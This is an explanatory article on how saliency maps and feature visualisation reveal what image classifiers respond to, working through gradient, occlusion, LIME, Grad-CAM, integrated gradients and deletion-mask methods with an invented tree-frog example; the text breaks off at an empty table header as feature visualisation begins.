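# Why image classifiers label objects by faces and other salient features: what saliency maps and feature visualisation show

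## What does an image classifier compute, and what would count as explaining its label?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tree frog", "pool table" or "balloon". The program is an artificial neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. The output doesn't include a reason for the label, so researchers have developed methods for finding one afterwards. A saliency map is a heatmap over one photograph that scores each region by its importance to a chosen label. Feature visualisation synthesises an image that strongly activates some part of the network or produces a high score for a whole class. Saliency maps often mark an animal's face, while for other objects they may mark a texture or the background.

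Two photographs serve as examples throughout. The first, of a tree frog, comes from O'Reilly's *Introduction to local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME)*, an article about a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin devised for making saliency maps. Google's Inception network labelled the photograph "tree frog" and gave lower probabilities to "pool table" and "balloon". The map for "tree frog" marked mainly the frog's face. According to the article, "pool table" came up because the frog's eyes and hands look like billiard balls on a green background, and "balloon" because the picture contains a heart. The second photograph shows a billiard ball, and it poses a different problem because the usual list of labels has no entry for that object.

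### From pixels to probabilities

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the frog photograph is 150,528 numbers. These pass through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, applies a simple non-linear step (often replacing negative values with zero) and passes on the result, called its activation. A feature is the property of images that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to.

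Features in early layers tend to be small and local, such as an edge or a patch of colour, and later layers combine them. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examined units in VGG-16, an older network. One unit in a late layer responded to fur, and another to what they called "animal on branch". For a photograph of a bee-eater, the second unit drew on earlier units for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. These names are people's interpretations of example images and are not stored in the network.

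The last layer has one output for each label. In the network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used for their experiments there were 1,000 of them. Each output is a class score, also known as a logit: a number without fixed bounds, higher when the computation favours the label. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. For a label c with class score S(c),

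P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)),

where the sum runs over every label k on the list. The scores in the following table are invented, and the list has only three labels to keep the arithmetic short.

| Label | Class score (invented) | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree frog | 6 | 403.4 | 84.4% |
| pool table | 4 | 54.6 | 11.4% |
| balloon | 3 | 20.1 | 4.2% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would leave the last column unchanged. This makes a probability awkward to explain. If the score for "pool table" fell from 4 to 1, the probability of "tree frog" would rise to about 95%, even though its own score stayed at 6. Simonyan and colleagues worked from the class score because a procedure for raising a probability can succeed by lowering the scores of other labels. They also tried using the probability and got less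 distinct images. LIME, as the O'Reilly article describes it, works from the probability, so a region can matter to its frog map partly because it affects the score for "pool table".

### The list of labels

Most of the networks in this field were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The *Dataset Card for ImageNet* on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, says the usual version has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts. ImageNet's makers collected candidate photographs from Flickr and search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check that each one showed the intended concept. For classification, each photograph has one label and no outline showing where the object is.

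The list is odd. Its first 398 entries are animals, and 118 of those are breeds of dog. It includes "tree frog", between "bullfrog" and "tailed frog". It has entries for nine kinds of ball (baseball, basketball, croquet ball, golf ball, ping-pong ball, rugby ball, soccer ball, tennis ball and volleyball) but none for a billiard ball, although it has one for "pool table, billiard table, snooker table".

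Softmax divides 100% among the labels on the list, which includes neither "billiard ball" nor "none of these". The classifier must therefore label a photograph of a lone billiard ball as something else. Because the network has no "billiard ball" score, a saliency map for the photograph has to be a map for a listed class, such as "pool table" or "ping-pong ball".

### What training rewards

At the start of training the weights are usually random. The training procedure gives the network a photograph, compares its probabilities with the correct label and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct label more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. In the invented example it is 0.17 when "tree frog" stands at 84.4%, and about 0.05 at 95%. The penalty depends only on this probability, so a weight change that makes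 the network respond to the frog's eyes, its wet green skin or the leaf underneath lowers it, provided that the feature occurs more often in photographs with this label than in the others. The leaf would be a spurious cue, because it predicts the label in the training photographs but is not part of the frog.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned the locations. At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by position,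 or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person would have picked shape, but nothing in the data showed that shape was the right answer, and testing on more pictures with the same arrangement could not have revealed which rule the network had learned.

The same can happen with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that recognised cows on grassland but not at the beach, and a pneumonia-detection network that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, the network made fairly good predictions despite having learned little about pneumonia.

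When Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, arranged training data so that several cues predicted the label equally well, the networks still relied on some more than others, generally those with a simpler description. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, find that which features a network uses depends both on how reliably a feature indicates the label and on how easily the network can extract it from the input. The architecture also affects which cues a network can use. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut in the toy case. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) concludes from earlier work on texture that the training data, and the ways engineers alter training images, can matter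 as much as the architecture. The training procedure therefore gives reason to expect certain cues, but experiments are needed to find out which ones a particular network uses for tree frogs.

### Kinds of network in use

A convolutional network slides many small filters across the picture, so a filter for, say, a dark round spot responds wherever such a spot appears. Simonyan and colleagues used this kind of network, as did much of the later research on explanation.

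A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 photograph becomes 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers in a single step. Its later layers use an operation called attention to combine information from all the patches at once, whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring positions.

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, differs in how it learns. An image network and a text network are trained together to produce similar lists of numbers for a photograph and its caption. To classify the frog, a user writes a short text for each candidate label and picks the one whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. The user can choose any labels, including "billiard ball". CLIP's image network can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer. *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware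 Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) isolates the effect of training by comparing two vision transformers of identical architecture, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other on CLIP's captions.

All of these are in use in 2026. In the spring, Hugging Face's *timm Top-20 Fastest Models* showed 20.8 million downloads for a small version of MobileNetV3, a convolutional classifier. Hugging Face also listed a large CLIP model from OpenAI at 28.8 million and a standard vision transformer from Google at 3.92 million. These counts cover the previous 30 days and record requests for files, many of which may come from automated systems, as Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. They show that people and programs still fetch all three kinds, but not how many people use each. Researchers also still use both convolutional networks and vision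 transformers. *Temporal Pseudo-RGB Encoding for Label-Free Detection of VEEV Infection* (2026), a study of virus infection in brain cells, runs the same test on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Transformers are the newer design, but they have not simply displaced convolutional networks. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) notes that modern convolutional networks recovered much of the transformers' advantage through larger filters and better training recipes.

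### "Where in this image?" and "what in general?"

In a simple statistical model, such as a formula that predicts a disease from age and heart rate, a reader can understand each input and follow the short calculation that produces the output. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, observes that neither is true of a deep network, because its inputs are pixels, which mean almost nothing individually, and its computation is too long to follow. According to Bau, the interpretation of units addresses the first problem by looking for meaningful quantities inside the network to replace pixels, and saliency mapping addresses the second by condensing the computation into a direct link between regions of the input and the output.

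There are two separate questions about the frog. The first is which parts of this photograph the "tree frog" score came from, which a saliency map is meant to answer. The second is what the network responds to in general when it gives any photograph a high "tree frog" score. Class visualisation, which is feature visualisation applied to the score of a whole class, addresses this second question. Simonyan and colleagues introduced both techniques for ImageNet classifiers in the same paper, and distinguished them by whether the result is specific to a particular image.

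A heatmap can show which part of an image influenced a label without showing which feature of that part mattered. Achtibat and colleagues show three portraits that a network had sorted into age groups. The heatmap marked the eye region in all three. By tracing the score back through individual units, they attributed the youngest label to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest partly to wrinkles around the eyes and on the lids. In another example, the heatmap for a woodpecker, the northern flicker, was strongest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe, but it could not show whether colour or shape had mattered. When the researchers added up the contributions of single units, the largest came from the dotted texture of the plumage.

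Even if a synthesised image shows that a unit responds to round black eyes, it does not show that the unit contributed to this frog's label.

The O'Reilly article's explanation of "pool table" conflates the questions of where in the image the evidence lies and what that evidence is. A saliency map can support the claim that the frog's eyes and hands raised the probability of "pool table". The claim that they did so because they look like billiard balls is a reasonable guess, but the heatmap alone cannot confirm it, since the same regions also contain skin, highlights and a lot of green.

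### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can answer the right question and still be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an essay on language-processing systems, distinguishes two standards that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process that led to the prediction. Either can occur without the other. A map that marks the frog's face is plausible because a person would look there too, so its plausibility is poor evidence that the network used the face. If the map marked the leaf, most people would find it strange, but it might accurately show that the network relied on a spurious cue.

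Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation with high plausibility and low faithfulness potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the prediction that does not match how the system reached it. They also argue that measures of faithfulness should not involve human opinion, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the network and would not need the explanation.

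An explanation can improve people's decisions without accurately describing how a system works. For example, a system could highlight random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

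Researchers cannot directly observe why a network produced a label, so they test an explanation's faithfulness through its consequences, for example by erasing the regions that a saliency map ranks highest and checking whether the score falls. These tests rest on assumptions that may fail. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem for language models, because different tests can capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation simpler than the network to be faithful for every input, and propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

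Heatmaps also rest on the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify but do not endorse. If the frog's eyes raised the score for "tree frog" only when green skin surrounded them, a map with one number per region could mark both the eyes and the skin but could not show that each depended on the other.

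## How does a saliency map show which part of the picture mattered?

There are many ways to calculate the numbers in a saliency map. Some methods use calculus to estimate how small changes to the photograph would affect the class score. Others edit the photograph and run the network again. Two methods can give different maps for the same photograph of a frog and the same network without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

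### The gradient of the class score

Suppose someone makes one pixel of the frog photograph slightly brighter, and the class score for "tree frog" rises or falls a little. For a very small change, dividing the change in score by the change in the pixel gives the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each of the 150,528 numbers in the photograph.

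Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient into a saliency map. They began with a linear classifier, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

In such a classifier the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular photograph x⁰ a linear function approximates it:

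S(x) ≈ S(x⁰) + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ), where wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x⁰.

The map shows the size of wᵢ at each pixel, using the largest of the three colour values. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out weight adjustments during training, computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass, so the map takes very little compute. Because the map ignores signs, a bright spot shows that the score is sensitive to that pixel, but not whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

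Simonyan and colleagues expected the sensitive pixels to lie on the object. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, after a colour-based step that spread each map over the rest of the object. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained on labels without boxes. The result suggests that the maps often fall on the right object, but not that the network used those pixels to choose the label.

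Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, objected that a linear classifier's gradient doesn't depend on the picture. The derivative with respect to pixel i is always wᵢ, so for a given class, the map for the tree frog would be identical to the map for the billiard ball or a blank wall. Take a classifier with only two pixels and the score S = 3a + b. In a picture where a = 0 and b = 5, the whole score comes from b, yet the gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b. The gradient describes how the score would respond to an arbitrary small change, which in a linear model depends on the class but not on the picture.

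In a deep network, the gradient does vary from photograph to photograph, which Fong and Vedaldi think reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. They think the problem can explain why gradient maps are diffuse, with strong responses in places that contain no obvious information. One remedy is to multiply each derivative by the pixel's value. For the two-pixel classifier, this "gradient × input" gives 0 for a and 5 for b, which are their actual contributions to the score. However, this method implicitly measures each pixel against zero, as though a pixel with the value zero were missing.

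SmoothGrad, another variant, adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. The result looks less speckled. For a linear classifier, the averaging makes no difference because every copy has the same gradient.

### Covering parts of the picture

A more direct method is to hide something and see what happens. Bau describes how Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus did this in 2014 by sliding a small grey square across the photograph and recording the score at each position:

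occlusion(p) = S(original photograph) − S(photograph with a grey square at position p).

Covering the picture changed the score much at only a few positions. The score for "Pomeranian" depended strongly on the dog's face, and the score for "car wheel" on the large wheel in the picture. Bau says these results were surprising because nobody had been sure that a dog classifier would depend on any small part of the image.

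Occlusion maps are easy to interpret because each number is the result of an edit that anyone can repeat. But they are slow to make, since one photograph requires hundreds of runs of the network. The size, shape and colour of the patch are also arbitrary, and a square that covers one of the frog's eyes leaves the other visible.

LIME, the method that produced the frog map in the O'Reilly article, hides several regions at once. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), makes many copies with random patches hidden, and records the network's probability for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the probability from which patches were visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The model's coefficients form the saliency map. Fong and Vedaldi report that LIME needs 5,000 copies for one image, and point out that the map can be no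 finer than the patches. RISE, a related method, also uses random masks, but it scores each pixel by the network's average output over the masks that left that pixel visible, without fitting a model.

### Class activation maps

Class activation mapping (CAM) works with units in a late layer instead of pixels. In a late convolutional layer, each unit has an activation at every position on a coarse grid. Write Aₖ(p) for the activation of unit k at position p, and N for the number of positions. Some networks finish by averaging each unit over the grid and taking a weighted sum of the averages. Leaving out the constant, the class score is

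S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σₚ Aₖ(p).

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the score is also an average over positions:

S = (1/N) Σₚ CAM(p), where CAM(p) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(p).

CAM(p) is therefore the exact contribution of position p to the score in this kind of network. The map shows where the features that favour "tree frog" were active. It is coarse, because networks that take 224 by 224 pixel images commonly produce a 7 by 7 grid, with one number for every 32 by 32 pixels. Software then enlarges and smooths the grid.

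Many networks do not end in this way. Grad-CAM extends the idea to them by replacing the weight wₖ with an average gradient:

αₖ = (1/N) Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p), and Grad-CAM(p) = Σₖ αₖAₖ(p).

If a network ends with averaging, ∂S/∂Aₖ(p) equals wₖ/N at every position p, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM on a different scale. In any other network, averaging the gradients is a rule of thumb. Bau notes that Grad-CAM lacks the simple theoretical justification that some other methods have, and that its inventors defended it by showing that it works. Most implementations set negative values in the map to zero, which removes regions that count against the label.

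Users normally apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer. The usual reason, given in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), is that this layer should offer the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. An earlier layer gives a sharper map of simpler features.

### A frog whose eyes and toes are both enough

The gradient and occlusion share a weakness, which a small invented example makes visible. Suppose a network's score for "tree frog" depends on three parts of the photograph, each with a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present):

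S = 4 × min(1, eye + toes) + leaf.

The expression min(1, eye + toes) rises as frog features appear but stops at 1. Either the eye or the toes alone can reach that limit. The leaf is a spurious cue that can add at most one point. In the photograph all three parts are fully present, so the score is 4 + 1 = 5.

At this point eye + toes equals 2, well past the limit. A slight change to either one leaves the score at 5, so the derivative for each is 0. The derivative for the leaf is 1, so a gradient map of this frog would mark only the leaf.

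Removing one part at a time gives the same answer. Removing only the eye or only the toes leaves the score at 5, because the remaining part keeps the first term at 4. Removing only the leaf lowers the score to 4. The frog evidence disappears only when the eye and the toes are removed together, which lowers the score from 5 to 1. So these two methods give all the credit to the leaf, which is worth one point, and none to the frog, which is worth four.

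Researchers call this flattening saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, warned that maps based on gradients can mislead where the local gradient is zero. Saturation also happens in real classifiers. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, faded a photograph in from black and plotted the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network, for the correct label. The output rose quickly while the picture was still dark and then barely changed. The plain gradient is measured at the finished photograph, so it misses that early rise.

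Grad-CAM can have the same problem, because it also uses gradients at the finished photograph. If the chosen layer had units for the eye, toes and leaf, and the min step came after that layer, the eye and toes would get a weight of zero. CAM avoids this problem because its networks apply only averaging and a weighted sum after the last convolutional layer.

LIME's result for the invented frog depends on how many parts it hides. If each part stays visible with probability p, independently of the others, and every sample has equal weight, the fitted coefficients for the eye and the toes are each 4 × (1 − p). At p = ½, each is 2. At p = 0.9, each is only 0.4, less than the leaf's 1, because few copies then have both the eye and the toes hidden.

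### Integrated gradients

If the gradient is uninformative at the finished photograph, one can collect it along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black one. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph, blending the two, and average the gradient over the whole journey. The credit for pixel i is

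IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). The first factor is how much the pixel's value changes between the two, and the integral is the average slope of the score over that change.

For the invented frog, let the baseline be 0 for all three parts. At stage α each part equals α, so eye + toes equals 2α and reaches its limit at α = ½. The derivative for the eye is 4 before that point and 0 afterwards, so the average is 2 and the eye gets 2. The toes also get 2. The leaf has a derivative of 1 throughout and gets 1. The credits add up to 5, the difference between the score for the photograph and the score for the baseline.

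The sum always works out this way, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Users can use it to check the calculation, because a computer approximates the integral with a sum over many blended images. They found that 20 to 300 blended images usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference. If the total is further off, the user needs more blended images.

They justify the method mainly with axioms. They had tried to compare methods by experiment but could not separate a saliency method's faults from those of the network it was meant to explain. So they asked what requirements any reasonable method should satisfy. One requirement, sensitivity, is that if the photograph and the baseline differ in a single feature and get different scores, that feature must receive some credit. The plain gradient fails this requirement. Another, implementation invariance, is that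 features must receive the same credit in any two networks that give the same output for every possible input.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) designed to deal with saturation in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, fails the second requirement. It compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference input and passes credit backwards in proportion to these differences. It does well on the frog. Eye + toes rises from 0 to 2 while the limited term rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½, so the eye gets 4 × ½ = 2 in a single backward pass. But Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function by different steps, and DeepLIFT gave them different credits. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that also passes the score backwards in shares, failed on the same pair.

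Integrated gradients follows a straight line because no other single path always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. If the path added the eye first and then the toes, the eye would get all 4 points and the toes none. The Shapley value from game theory, used in the method SHAP, instead averages over every possible order of adding the inputs. For the frog, it also gives 2, 2 and 1. But the two methods can disagree. For the function min(a, b), with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to a, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

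Integrated gradients does not show how the parts work together, either. A different network with the score S = 2 × eye + 2 × toes + leaf would have the same credits of 2, 2 and 1. Hiding the eye would lower that network's score by two points but would not change the original network's score. The map alone does not show whether the eye or the toes would be enough or whether each adds its own share, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not explain such interactions.

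### Learning what to delete

Occlusion missed the frog because it hid one part at a time, and trying every combination of pixels is impossible. Fong and Vedaldi let an optimisation procedure search for the combination. They place a mask m over the photograph, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. Where m is 1 the photograph stays as it is, and where m is 0 a blurred version replaces it. (They also tried a constant colour and random noise.) The search looks for the mask that minimises

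λ × Σ(1 − mᵢ) + f(photograph edited with m),

where f is the network's output for the label, in their experiments the probability, and λ is the price of deleting a pixel. The first term keeps the deleted area small and the second makes the output fall. A low mask value therefore marks an important pixel, which is why published versions often show the map inverted.

If f is the frog's class score and λ is 1.5, leaving the photograph alone gives a total of 5. Deleting the leaf adds a penalty of 1.5 and lowers the score to 4, for a total of 5.5. Deleting only the eye gives 6.5. Deleting the eye and toes gives 3 + 1 = 4, slightly better than the 4.5 for deleting everything. This is the lowest total, so the best mask deletes parts of the frog and keeps the leaf. The result depends on λ. Below 1, the best mask deletes the leaf as well, and above 2 it deletes nothing.

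Saturation can still stop the search at the start, because the search follows the gradient in small steps, and no small step from the untouched photograph towards deleting the eye lowers the score. Fong and Vedaldi therefore start with a central circle of blur, just large enough to produce 99% of the effect of blurring the whole image. In the invented example, a search that starts with all three parts deleted restores the leaf, because this adds 1 to the score but reduces the penalties by 1.5. It leaves the eye and toes deleted.

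The reverse problem is to keep as little of the picture as possible while preserving the output. With the same λ, the frog's eye alone and its toes alone are equally good solutions. Deletion finds everything that must be removed before the network stops recognising the frog, whereas preservation finds one set of evidence that is enough for the network to recognise it. To interpret a map that marks only a frog's face, we need to know which of these problems the method was solving.

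The following table gives the results for the invented frog.

| Method | What it measures | Eye | Toes | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a very small change to this photograph | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion, one part at a time | Loss of score when that part alone is hidden | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, each part visible half the time | Average effect of a part when others may be hidden too | 2 | 2 | 1 |
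| Grad-CAM, on a layer before the min step | Where features with a positive average gradient are active | 0 | 0 | above 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | Share of the rise in score from baseline to photograph | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deletion mask, λ = 1.5 | Smallest area whose removal lowers the score enough to justify its size | deleted | deleted | kept |

Neural networks can respond wildly to small, structured patterns that never occur in photographs, and an optimiser searching freely over pixels for a lower score will find them. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's early attempts, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it drew sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. To make such artefacts less likely, they learned a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it, penalised abrupt changes within it, and shifted it randomly by a few pixels during the search. Blurring the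 masked region also produced fewer artefacts than replacing it with noise or a constant colour.

Anyone can check the method's result by making the edit. In a photograph of a truck, a different saliency method had marked the rear bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the probability of the truck label rose from 0.717 to 0.850. The probability fell substantially when they blurred a box based on their own mask, which marked the upper half of the truck. They also used masks of this kind to compare the importance of animals' eyes and feet, and to discover that a "chocolate sauce" label depended on a spoon.

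### Maps for vision transformers

Most of these methods work on vision transformers without modification, because they need only the photograph, the class score and sometimes a gradient. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024), for example, applies several of them to a transformer. Grad-CAM also needs a grid of positions, which the patches provide (14 by 14 for the frog photograph), and a layer where the patch outputs affect the class score. Many transformers compute the score from one extra list of numbers, the class token, so the final patch outputs have no effect on it and their gradients are zero. For these transformers, Grad-CAM users have to choose an earlier layer.

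Transformers also produce attention maps, which are easy to display over the photograph but don't show how much each patch mattered to a label. In each attention step, the network calculates how much of the information for one patch to draw from every other patch, and a bright patch on the map is one from which it drew a lot at that step. The basic map is the same whether the user wants to know about "tree frog" or "pool table", because it contains nothing about either score. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against treating attention as an explanation in an older kind of language network, because information also reaches the output by other routes. The warning applies to vision transformers too, where each patch's numbers also bypass every attention step through a direct connection.

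Attention rollout adds the residual connection to each layer's table of attention proportions, then multiplies the tables together to estimate how much of each original patch reaches the final layer. This estimate is the same for every label. Other methods weight the attention by the gradient of the class score, so "tree frog" and "pool table" can have different maps, but these maps also have the gradient's problem with saturation.

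Transformers make it easier to hide parts of a picture. A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, but a transformer can process a shorter list of patches, so the user can leave out the frog's eye instead of painting over it. Picard and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues, which found that this makes the problem of removing information slightly better defined. However, the transformer may have had little training on incomplete pictures.

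With CLIP, the methods above apply to the similarity between the photograph and the user's text. The text "a photograph of a billiard ball" can therefore produce a separate map for the billiard ball.

### The baseline problem

Every method that removes something from a picture has to replace it with something else. Occlusion uses grey, Fong and Vedaldi prefer blur, and integrated gradients usually starts from black. Sundararajan and colleagues chose black because it represents the absence of objects and gives the labels a score near zero, but it is a poor choice for some photographs.

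Suppose the billiard ball is black. The formula for integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's credit by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the pixel's value in the photograph minus its value in the baseline. If the baseline is also black, both values are 0 for a black pixel, so the pixel gets zero credit however strongly the network's score depends on the ball.

The effect is clearest with another invented score, this time for "pool table":

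S = 4 × green × (1 − ball).

"Green" is the amount of green light from the cloth and "ball" is the brightness of the ball, both between 0 and 1. The score is high when bright green surrounds something dark. In the photograph, green is 1 and ball is 0, so the score is 4. From a black baseline, where both are 0, integrated gradients credits the cloth with all 4 points and the ball with none, even though painting the ball white would reduce the score to zero. From a white baseline, where both are 1 (white contains full green), the ball gets all 4 points and the cloth gets none. Both sets of credits add up correctly, and each is valid for its own baseline, but two people who each saw only one of the maps would draw opposite conclusions.

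Sturmfels and colleagues found the same thing in a real classifier, where the map for a photograph of a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of a black camera. Dark pixels are affected too, according to *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), which adds that an all-black image is unlike anything most networks saw in training. Replacing the black image with one of another colour makes the map miss objects of that colour instead. An input of zeros is also not always black. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from the photographs they trained their network on, so for that network zeros represent the average image.

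A blurred baseline avoids a fixed colour but favours edges and fine texture, because smooth regions change little when blurred. The inside of a plain billiard ball would receive less credit than its outline. Blur may also leave some of the evidence in the baseline. If the baseline for the invented frog contained half an eye, half the toes and half the leaf, eye + toes would already equal 1, its limit. The score would rise only from 4.5 to 5, with credits of 0 for the eye, 0 for the toes and 0.5 for the leaf, so the frog would again be missing from the map.

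Random noise can match a pixel by chance, so Sturmfels and colleagues suggest averaging over many noise images to reduce the effect. They also discuss a variant called expected gradients, which uses other photographs from the training set as baselines and averages the results. A black ball then gets credit, because most other photographs have something lighter in that position. This method takes more computation and requires choosing which photographs to use. Sturmfels and colleagues compared these options but declined to name a best one, because each reflects a different idea of what it means for part of a picture to be missing.

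Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, tried to make the replacement realistic. They argued that grey squares and blur test how a network responds to strange images, which is not what the user wants to know. They filled the deleted region using a generative model, a network trained to complete pictures so that they look natural. Their maps had fewer scattered marks outside the object than maps based on blur, noise or an average colour.

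Picard and colleagues object that a realistic replacement can restore the evidence it was supposed to remove. Their example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the user deletes the snow, a good generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. The classifier still labels the picture a husky, so the snow appears unimportant. A model that could paint a new eye on the frog would hide the importance of eyes in the same way. Realistic replacements therefore help most when the network relies on the object and not its surroundings, which the user of a saliency map can't assume in advance.

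Picard and colleagues' main finding is that Deletion, a common test for comparing saliency methods, ranks the methods differently depending on what replaces the deleted pixels. In this test, a program replaces pixels with a baseline, such as black or noise, in the order of importance that a map gives them, and researchers take a faster fall in the class score as evidence for a better map. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, a convolutional network. A method could look more faithful than its rivals when black replaced the pixels and less faithful when noise did. The test was just as unstable on a vision transformer. Sturmfels and colleagues had noticed a related pattern in 1,000 photographs, where integrated gradients with a blurred baseline did particularly well when the test also removed pixels by blurring.

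Picard and colleagues show that even for a linear classifier, the test favours methods that match its way of removing pixels, so the dependence doesn't come only from the complexity of deep networks. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, so the best possible order is the one that gradient × input gives, and occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients from zero agree with it. Adding random noise to the pixel instead changes the score by an amount that depends on wᵢ but not on xᵢ, and they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are the best methods for that replacement.

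They then examined the replacements. A good replacement should remove information without making the image unlike those the network was trained on, but none of the standard choices did both. The ones that removed more information also made the image less like the training images. Replacements that look blank to a person can also contain evidence for a label. When given an image made entirely of one replacement, ResNet50 often labelled it with high confidence.

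They propose making a separate blank image for each network. Optimisation adjusts an image until the activations in the layer before the class scores are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. The resulting image removed information with less distortion than the standard replacements did. It is a synthetic pattern that differs greatly between networks, so an image that works as a blank for one classifier may still activate another.

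## How does feature visualisation show what the network responds to?

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, adjusts an image's pixels to make the activation of a chosen unit or feature, or the score for a class, as high as possible. Picard and colleagues used the same kind of search in the opposite direction to make their blank images, adjusting pixels until a network's late activations were close to zero.

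### Climbing the score

The search usually starts from an image of faint random noise. The program runs the image through the network, measures the target and uses backpropagation to find the gradient, as it would for a gradient saliency map. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the target, and repeats this a few hundred times. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. One step is

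x ← x + η × ∇ₓ[S(τ(x)) − λR(x)],

where x is the image, η the step size and S the target. The symbol τ stands for a small random change to the image, such as a shift of a few pixels, which the program draws afresh at every step. R is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its strength.

The invented frog classifier from the previous section, S = 4 × min(1, eye + toes) + leaf, shows how the search proceeds. Suppose the starting noise contains traces of an eye and a leaf, η is 0.05, no part can exceed 1, and the program uses neither random changes nor a penalty.

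| Step | Eye | Toes | Leaf | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
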